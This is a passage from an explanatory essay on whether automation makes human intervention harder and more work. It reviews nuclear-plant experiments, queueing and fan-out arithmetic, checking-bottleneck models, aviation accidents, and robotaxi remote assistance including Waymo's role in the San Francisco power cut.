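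Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that Jamieson and Skraaning had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, because a plant valve had failed while the procedure system meant to help the crew kept working. A comparable hospital study would test whether doctors can treat a bleeding patient when their software works properly. More capable software may well help with that, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software breaks down or recommends fluids for a patient whose heart can't cope with them.

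This objection is decisive for the 2019 study's performance results, and Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier work supports it. In 2018 they added the experiment to a table of the professional studies, where they entered its null result under routine performance and left the column for a return to manual control blank. But Wickens and colleagues quote the 2019 article as stating that the study had no measure of routine performance. On either description, the experiment did not compare crews' performance when the procedure system worked with their performance when it failed.

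Wickens and colleagues also question the improvement in situation awareness. The measure was based on operators' judgments of how important various plant readings were, which they could make without knowing the current readings. A doctor may know that blood pressure matters after an operation and still not have noticed that it has fallen. The measure probably had some meaning, since Jamieson and Skraaning report that it responded to changes in the scenario, but it is weak evidence of whether the operators were following events.

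They also object that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. When the same eight crews work under two conditions, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A moderate loss of performance could therefore easily go unnoticed. The small sample weakens a claim that automation has no effect, but it is not evidence that an effect exists.

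### What counts as a failure?

Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what models of human performance can explain. They use three aviation safety events to challenge narrow definitions.

They have a point, because it is often unclear whether the automation has failed. If a blood pressure sensor slips off the patient's arm, the software may process the false readings as designed and still give a dangerous dose. A theory that covered only broken software would miss this case. But the 2019 study wouldn't count even under a wider definition of failure, because its procedure system neither malfunctioned nor, as far as Wickens and colleagues could tell, gave the crews wrong guidance.

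Two of Jamieson and Skraaning's other experiments are suggestive at most. In one, run on a simulator at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after failures, situation awareness or workload. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. If each worked in all three conditions, the reported statistic, F(2,10), implies only six participants. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. Jamieson and Skraaning searched 144 observations for signs that operators were out of the loop, found 17 probable cases, and concluded after expert review that performance did not show the expected decline. They tested only a high level of automation, so they could not tell whether operators would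 have done better with less.

A further experiment raises the more basic problem of how to rank scenarios by their level of automation. In 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce that sorting from records of how long and how often each automatic device had been active. Different calculations gave different orders, and they could justify almost any classification. A nuclear plant has controllers, protective systems and automatic start-up programs running at once, and there is no obvious way to combine them into one measure. According to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that they cite, several airlines began with a fixed hierarchy of automation levels for pilots but dropped it because crews combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fit a single ranking.

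This is a strong argument against using a whole plant's automation level to predict how its crew will perform. It is a weaker argument against experiments like the one with the robotic arm, where researchers changed one function and kept the rest of the task the same.

### Newer tests

Recent experiments have not settled whether professionals show the effect. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants. Operators performed better and had lower mental workload at the high level of automation, but their situation awareness fell. The lumberjack model predicts this pattern when automation works, but Jamieson and Skraaning had found awareness rising in the same industry. Hall et al. (2023) found some performance benefits for computer-based procedures that displayed plant indicators but had no built-in controls, so even routine performance may not improve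 with every added function.

Workload is also less predictable than the meta-analysis might suggest. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* compared a system that needed the operator's consent for each action with one that acted unless the operator objected. With the second system, operators responded faster to a secondary task, which suggests they had attention to spare, but their own ratings during the work and their heart rate variability pointed to a higher workload.

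Real systems often combine several degrees of automation, which can fail separately. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports a simulated air traffic control task in which people had a higher-degree aid and a lower-degree aid that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. If the highlighting remained reliable, it could help people when the higher-degree aid failed. When both failed, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to show them where to look.

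## How can a system that makes fewer errors need more human work?

The workload claim is about totals, so arithmetic can show when it would be true. Imagine a retailer whose software decides refund requests and passes doubtful ones to an employee. Each case passed on in this way is an escalation, and the escalation rate is the share of all actions that the software passes on. The employee's work is then

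human work = actions × escalation rate × minutes per case.

The figures for this retailer are illustrative. At first, the software handles 1,000 requests a day and escalates 5% of them. Each escalated case takes 6 minutes of human work, so the 50 cases take 5 hours. The retailer then improves the software and extends it to every kind of complaint in all its markets. It now handles 20,000 requests a day and escalates only 1%, but each escalated case takes 15 minutes because only the hard ones remain. The 200 cases take 50 hours, which is ten times as much human work as before, even though the escalation rate fell from 5% to 1%.

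Let N be the number of actions, e the escalation rate and t the time per case, with 1 for before the change and 2 for after. Work grows when

(N₂/N₁) × (t₂/t₁) > e₁/e₂.

Human work increases when growth in volume times growth in time per case exceeds the factor by which the escalation rate falls. Here, the combined growth is 20 × 2.5 = 50, while the escalation rate falls by a factor of 5. To stay at 5 hours a day, the retailer would have to cut the escalation rate to 0.1%.

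Leaving the employee only the harder cases doesn't by itself increase total work. Suppose that 40 of the original 50 cases took 3.75 minutes each and the other 10 took 15 minutes each. If the software learns to settle the 40 easy ones, the average rises from 6 to 15 minutes because only the hard cases remain, but total work falls from 5 hours to 2.5. Total work grows only if more cases come in or if the same case takes longer than it used to, perhaps because the employee is out of practice or first has to find out what the software has already done.

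Whether automation increases human work also depends on the baseline. Handling all 20,000 requests by hand, at 6 minutes each, would take employees 2,000 hours a day, so the software saves a great deal of labour compared with doing the same job without it. Human work per request also fell, from 18 seconds to 9, but the retailer still needs 45 more hours of work a day than before.

The formula leaves out spot checks, time spent watching the system and the work of maintaining it. It also assumes that the escalation rate doesn't change with volume, though it may. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates AI coding agents that escalate in proportion to the work they complete, at a rate that rises as shortcuts and unrepaired faults build up in the code.

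### Errors that nobody catches

Some errors never reach the employee, and the employee misses others. Suppose the first version of the software gets 2% of its 1,000 daily decisions wrong and people catch 90% of those errors, which leaves 2 a day. The improved version gets only 0.4% of 20,000 daily decisions wrong, but people catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 32. If they still caught 90%, 8 would remain, so higher volume multiplies the uncorrected errors by four and weaker checking multiplies them by four again. Each customer's risk of an uncorrected error still falls slightly, from 0.2% to 0.16%. But if each error takes two hours to fix later, repairs grow from 4 hours a day to 64, which is more time than the escalated cases take.

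A drop from 90% to 60% is an assumption, though people do miss more errors when errors are rare. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give another reason, which involves no lapse of attention. In their model, a team checks AI drafts while other tasks wait, and it is worth checking a draft only if the probability that it contains an error is above

π* = θ / (κK).

Here θ is the loss from delaying everything else in the queue through extra checking, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ, so sensible reviewers let riskier drafts pass. In one numerical example, making risky drafts more common raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. This result is derived for ideal reviewers rather than observed in real ones, but it does mean that a manager who finds people checking less can't assume they have become complacent.

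### Why a small increase in work can cause long waits

The original 5 hours of work fit easily into one employee's eight-hour day. But cases arrive irregularly, and some have to wait while the employee finishes others. The standard formula for a queue with one person serving it is

average wait = service time × u / (1 − u),

where service time is the average time a case takes and u is the share of time the person is busy. The employee is busy 62.5% of the day, so a 6-minute case waits 10 minutes on average. Now suppose the improved software handles only 3,000 requests a day. It escalates 30 cases of 15 minutes each, which makes 7.5 hours of work and keeps the employee busy about 94% of the day. Work has grown by half, but the average wait is now 3 hours and 45 minutes. Someone with so little spare time takes very long to catch up after several cases arrive together.

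The formula gives a long-run average. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the time each one takes varies widely (following an exponential distribution), and that one person handles them in order and carries any backlog over to the next day. Cases would wait less if several people shared a queue at the same workload per person. If u reaches 1, the queue grows without limit.

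Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general version, which multiplies the result by (1 + c²)/2, where c² is the variance of the service times divided by the square of their average. c² is 1 under the assumption above and 0 if every case takes equally long, which would halve the wait. Rare, very long cases increase c². In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of tasks come back for lengthy repairs, so the average is 51 minutes. Although that average is shorter, if a new task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it. The AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the time it saves on the average task then outweighs the effect of the occasional long repair.

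Real escalations are often not independent either, because one fault or one change in the world can affect thousands of decisions at once. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system that sometimes enters a less reliable state, in which more cases need a person. They prove that if cases too risky to automate arrive faster, on average, than staff can handle them, no rule for choosing which cases to escalate can keep both the risk and the queue within bounds.

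A large backlog can build up even below that limit. Suppose that on one day in twenty, the retailer's software escalates 10% of its 20,000 requests instead of 1%. That day brings 500 hours of work instead of 50. The daily average is 72.5 hours, so a team that can work 80 hours a day has enough capacity in the long run, but it would need 14 ordinary days to clear the backlog from one bad day.

A refund can wait days for a human, but a driverless car that has stopped in traffic needs remote help quickly. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalation as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can be undone. If no operator can respond in time, the system must treat the action as refused.

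### How many robots can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers approached the same problem from the other side and asked how many machines a person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out. A robot's neglect time is how long it can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and its interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula as

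fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot can run alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can handle ten robots by attending to the other nine while the first runs alone. Crandall and colleagues present this as an upper bound. It assumes that the robots are identical, that none depends on another or can do another's job, and that average times describe each robot well. With ten robots, the person is also always busy, and the queue formula then gives an infinite wait. The bound can therefore be reached only if the robots need help at evenly spaced times.

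In practice, several robots may need help at once, and the supervisor has to work out what each one has been doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated an operator supervising several drones and added these delays to the calculation. The predicted number of drones the operator could manage fell by up to 67%, mainly because of time lost when the operator did not notice that a drone needed attention. It fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the two most common fan-out models in an experiment and found that both overestimated how many robots a person could manage. They attribute this to the difference between how long a robot can run alone and how long its supervisor thinks it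 can. A supervisor who misjudges this time either wastes attention by returning too early or leaves the robot idle by returning too late.

More autonomy does not guarantee that even a single robot needs less attention. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that takes instructions written in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the person has less free time than before.

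### Why does the volume grow?

Suppose a better robot can run alone for 19 minutes instead of 9. A supervisor of ten robots could keep ten and be free half the time, or supervise twenty and be as busy as before. Researchers who study work with complex systems expect the second outcome. Their law of stretched systems states that every system operates at full capacity, and that people use any improvement to do more or to work faster. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, includes it among the laws that govern cognitive work, and Hollnagel (2018) credits it to Lawrence Hirschhorn. *Going Solid* (2005) applies it to hospitals, which routinely work at the limits of their capacity. A hospital that discharges patients sooner may admit more patients instead of keeping beds free.

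This is a law only in a loose sense, because it doesn't predict how fast the extra activity will appear or when demand will run out. The retailer, for example, cannot decide more refund requests than customers send. The law is also not enough to support the workload claim. If the supervisor was fully busy with ten robots and is now fully busy with twenty, total human work has not changed. For the total to rise, the organisation has to expand so much that it needs more supervisors. The retailer's improved software halved the human work per request, so its total rises only once volume has more than doubled.

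### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Several economic models from 2026 start from the premise that machines make output cheap while human checking stays scarce. In Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience,

where feedback time is how long it takes for the truth about a result to emerge. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, but an investor may need years to find out whether backing a company was a mistake. Experience makes checking quicker, though experienced people also cost more. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the range of tasks that machines can do cheaply will grow faster than the range that people can afford to check. They add that automation removes the junior work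 through which future checkers would have gained their experience. On a larger scale, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the tasks still left to people act as "weak links" that delay the gains in economic growth.

A bottleneck need not increase human work. Where checking costs a firm more than it is worth, Catalini and colleagues expect the firm to deploy the system unchecked. Human hours then stay the same or fall, but the firm misses errors, some of which other people have to repair. The model's result also depends largely on the premise that checking requires human time. Catalini and colleagues reject using AI to check AI because the two may share blind spots, but this objection is weaker where a mechanical test can show whether the output is right.

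Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, allows for such tests. If a share m of the checking is mechanical, V is the available human time, κ the human time that the remaining, non-mechanical checking takes per output, and G the number of outputs, the share that gets checked is

m + (1 − m) × V / (κG), up to a maximum of 1.

If machines can do a fifth of the checking and there are enough people to do half of the rest, 60% of it gets done. If the number of outputs doubles and the number of people stays the same, the share falls to 40%. If machines can do all the checking, the share stays at 100% however many outputs there are.

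Gan also looked at peer review at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers have kept up with growing submissions, at about four reviews per paper since 2021, but since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident. Reviewers seem to be under strain, responding to the higher volume partly by doing more work and partly by working less carefully. These trends do not show that AI caused the strain, and shorter reviews are not necessarily worse. An organisation can also limit human work in advance. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the total time reviewers spend in each period, for example at 100 hours a week. This keeps their workload from growing, but anything beyond the cap has to wait or be handled another way.

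*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking doesn't have to grow with the number of machine actions. In its model, a firm can let AI carry out several consecutive steps and have a person check only the final result. For example, an AI system might fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, which a data scientist would then read. Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but doesn't add a check. In the workload formula, actions rise while checks per action fall, so human work can stay constant. Demirer and colleagues also found that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other in a workflow, as the model predicts.

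That finding supports the idea of chains but does not test the model's assumption that the final check takes the same time however long the chain is. A report based on the wrong data can read just as well as a correct one, so a data scientist who wants to rule out that error has to go back through the earlier steps, as reviewers of AI-written code sometimes do. Long chains save the most work when the end result reveals any error made along the way.

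Automation can also help an overloaded team keep up. Bartolucci and Vivo show that it does so if review plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the task by hand, and if the AI handles enough of the tasks. With the times from their example, a team that receives 10% more work than it can do by hand would have to send at least 61% of its tasks through the AI to stop the queue from growing.

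### Lifts and unattended metros

Lift operators used to open and close the doors, control the speed and stop the car level with each floor. Automatic lifts eliminated nearly all operators' jobs. Part of the work went to passengers, who now press the buttons, and part to technicians, inspectors and the people who answer the emergency telephone.

Lift journeys have increased greatly since then, but the break-even condition shows why human work did not grow with them. Suppose an operator spends one minute on every journey, whereas an automatic lift needs a technician for two hours once every 50,000 journeys. Journeys would have to increase more than 400-fold before technicians worked as many hours as the operators had. The first step from manual to automatic operation can therefore reduce human work even after a very large increase in volume. The workload claim is more plausible for later steps,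 such as the retailer's, where people already handle only a small share of the actions and a further improvement mainly allows the organisation to expand.

Lifts also need little human intervention, and the work involved is usually simple. The car moves along fixed rails in a closed shaft, so few situations arise that its designers did not foresee. If the power fails, a brake holds the car in place. Passengers stuck between floors are seldom in danger and can usually wait for a technician. The shaft and the number of people in the building limit how many journeys each lift can make.

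Unattended metro lines, such as line 14 in Paris and the Copenhagen Metro, share much of this. Trains run on their own tracks, platform doors or other barriers and sensors keep people away from them, and the control system can stop a train when something is wrong. But stopping is safe less often than in a lift. A train on fire should normally continue to the next station, because passengers would be in more danger in the tunnel. Traffic volume is also limited, though less strictly than in a lift, because an operator that doesn't need a driver for each train can run shorter trains more often, until they are as close together as is safe.

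People still work on these lines. Controllers in a central room watch the traffic, speak to passengers and deal with faults, while other staff help people in stations, reach stranded trains and maintain the equipment. Counting only the drivers no longer needed would therefore overstate the saving in labour. A fair comparison would count all staff hours per passenger journey, including any new posts in stations and the control room.

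## What have aircraft and automated cars shown?

When something goes wrong, a lift or metro train can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in traffic may cause a new problem. The people supervising aircraft and automated cars therefore sometimes have only minutes or seconds to act.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with the autopilot holding its height and course. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight computers removed the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand,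 at night, without a speed reading they could trust.

According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the false readings lasted only about a minute. The co-pilots needed to hold the nose angle and thrust steady until the correct speed readings returned. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled within about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Neither the co-pilots nor the captain, who returned to the cockpit soon afterwards, recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

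This supports the difficulty claim. The co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the sensor data. When the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again, so lowering the nose seemed to cause the stall.

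A single crash can't show how much of the difficulty came from automation and how much from darkness, poor training or a confusing warning. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. The crash also complicates the claim that automation makes human intervention more important. This crew's intervention mattered so much because it was wrong. The aircraft was flying steadily when the autopilot disconnected, and the crew would probably have been safe if they had changed very little.

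### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two 737 MAX accidents, the automation created the emergency. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which changed how it handled at steep nose-up angles, and added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It used only one sensor at a time, and it could act again seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

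Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would notice an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counteract it within a few seconds, using a procedure they already knew. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the faulty sensor. In the accidents, the false sensor reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots faced several apparent problems at once. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

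On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 spent several minutes countering MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely.

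By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the procedure. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Telling pilots about MCAS was therefore not enough to make taking over from it manageable.

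These accidents support the difficulty claim and the stronger form of the importance claim, that automation can make emergencies worse. A pilot's skill at diagnosing an MCAS failure mattered only because Boeing had added MCAS and made it depend on a single sensor. This is an example of Bainbridge's first irony, that designers make errors too. But the accidents do not show that all additional automation would make emergencies worse. Boeing later kept MCAS but made it compare two sensors and act only once per event, which made the pilots' task much easier.

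### Fewer deaths, harder remaining cases

Flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines automated it. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimated the risk of death from an accident or attack each time a passenger boards a flight. The risk fell 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–17 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX accidents.

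Automation is only part of the reason flying has become safer, because engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also improved. Some of the most useful automation, such as the systems that warn of high ground ahead, leaves the flying to the pilots. Even so, the figures show that automation has not made flying more dangerous overall.

They are still compatible with the importance claim. Suppose automation reduces accidents from 100 to 10, and those involving a pilot's mistake from 60 to 8. Pilots' mistakes now contribute to 80% of accidents instead of 60%. An airline that looks only at the percentage might conclude that its pilots have become worse, and one that looks only at the total number of accidents might cut the training that keeps that number low.

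Aviation offers little support for the workload claim. Many airliners of the 1960s needed a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and automation helped airlines eliminate the engineer's position. Airlines employ more pilots today because they fly more, but each flight needs fewer people in the cockpit.

### Drivers who only supervise

Drivers have less time to take over than pilots do. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was steering, accelerating and braking, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if it made a mistake.

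According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait another second before reacting, to avoid hard braking after false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. At about 39 mph, the car travelled about 11 feet in that time.

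The operator of the Uber test car had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months earlier.

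Braking for someone in the road would have been simple, but it was hard to stay ready to brake while the car did the driving. However, the case is weak evidence that automation caused the inattention, since people also look at their phones when they drive manually.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested drivers who were looking at the road. They had 76 people supervise a car on a test track for about 30 minutes while it steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

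The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither measure prevented these crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it. People may trust a car more on a test track, where they can assume researchers will keep them safe, so 28% is not an estimate of what would happen on public roads. The crashes do show that a camera that tracks drivers' gaze can't establish whether they understand they need to act.

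Supervising also feels like less work than driving. In a meta-analysis of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving, De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) found that drivers rated their workload at about 44 out of 100 when driving by hand, 39 with adaptive cruise control and 23 when the car also steered. Drivers in the most automated cars completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car screen as manual drivers. Automation could improve drivers' awareness of the road if they were motivated or told to watch for hazards, but their awareness declined when they turned to other tasks. These results count against the workload claim for the person in the car, but the spare attention drivers gain helps explain why a takeover can be difficult.

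### Remote assistants

Robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, but the companies that run them employ remote assistants. When a car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to an assistant, who looks at the scene and gives advice. In most companies' systems, the software keeps driving and can reject the advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

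The most detailed figures on how often people help automated cars come from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Gizmodo reported that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, largely confirmed this on an internet forum, saying that cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, with a session every four to five miles. He said the mileage figure counted sessions that the cars started, and that the cars resolved many of these before a person looked, according to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023).

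Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. If an assistant covers 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time, the assistant is busy 30% of the time. With 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time, this rises to 80%, and the assistant has little spare time to help when several cars need it at once.

An automated car that requests human help less often is not always safer. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Anyone who knew she was under the car would have kept it still, but the software moved it without first getting human advice. Cruise soon paused its driverless service.

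Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has disclosed how many assistants it has but not how often they help. In *Advice, not control* (2026), it reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, more than twice as many cars per assistant as at Cruise. The comparison is rough because Waymo's figure includes parked cars, while Cruise may have counted only cars on the road.

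Waymo also wrote in its letter to Markey that its assistants answer requests from a shared pool, usually within seconds, instead of watching particular cars. The cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Assistants therefore avoid the long, uneventful watch that made the Tempe operator's job so hard, but they have to judge each scene without having followed the drive.

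A remote assistant's advice can be wrong, and the car may follow it. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had said that its software can reject unsuitable advice. The case supports the importance claim, because one person's answer led the car to break a rule meant to protect children. It does not show that the judgement was harder than it would have been for a driver in the car, since the assistant may just have made a mistake.

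### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But in some cases a car first sent a request to a remote assistant and waited for confirmation that it could go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

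The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and for the first few hours they had no notable trouble. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that from about 5 pm the cars sent their assistants far more requests than usual, and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

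Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority mistook stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. The count also includes cars held up in ordinary traffic, so some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases.

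Much of the extra work fell on people who did not work for Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers, who were already taking about 40% more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because the company still had to clear its cars from the streets.

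The power cut is good evidence for a limited form of the workload claim. The rule for requesting help generated a manageable number of requests from a small fleet, but too many when one event affected hundreds of cars at once. The same thing happens in the queueing models where a single fault escalates many cases together. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out on the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's site that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each request goes to a different assistant as a separate case.

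This case gives little support to the difficulty claim. Confirming that a car may cross a junction is usually a simple judgement, but nobody was free to make it. The seriousness of a delay also depended on where the car was, since a delay that would be a nuisance on an empty street could hold up an ambulance elsewhere.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the need for confirmation. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context so they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert. These changes should help in the next power cut. But the city had seen signs of trouble before. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. An earthquake could cause damaged roads, fires and evacuations as well as dark signals, so reducing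 one kind of request may not prevent a surge of others.

### Is human work per mile falling?

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. By the end of June 2026, they had driven over 270 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than a human benchmark, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

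Waymo calculates these figures itself, but insurance data are consistent with them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for the general driving population, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. The differences were almost as large when the comparison was with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. As with aircraft, automation seems to have reduced total harm even though some remaining failures depend on people.

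The February staffing figures also allow a rough estimate of human work. With 70 people on duty around the clock, remote assistants worked 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet drove about 4 million miles. That is about 340 miles for each hour of remote assistance, or just under 11 seconds of staff time per mile, including time spent waiting for requests. Compared with a taxi driver averaging 20 mph, each hour of remote assistance replaces about 17 hours of driving.

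Outsiders can't calculate whether the time per mile is falling, because only one staffing figure is public. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile and that it expected this to continue, but it did not give the rate. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help.

Demand for driverless rides is growing. Waymo completed 1.53 million of them in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wants to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months.

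At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 467 assistants on duty instead of 70. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes a little over four full-time employees, so the workforce would grow from about 300 to almost 2,000. To keep to 70 posts, Waymo would have to cut the staff time each car needs by a factor of almost seven. Halving that time would reduce the help needed per mile, but total remote work would still more than triple. That increase over its smaller fleet would fit the workload claim, although Waymo would still use far less labour than 20,000 taxis that each need a driver.

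Remote assistants are also only a small part of the staff. Waymo's letter lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and drivers who test the technology. The company had also trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars by the end of 2025. Conventional taxis need mechanics and cleaners too, so only some of this work is new. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. If the same is true of the whole fleet, remote assistance takes about 20 seconds per passenger mile instead of 11, although conventional taxis also drive many miles empty.

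## What have military systems shown?

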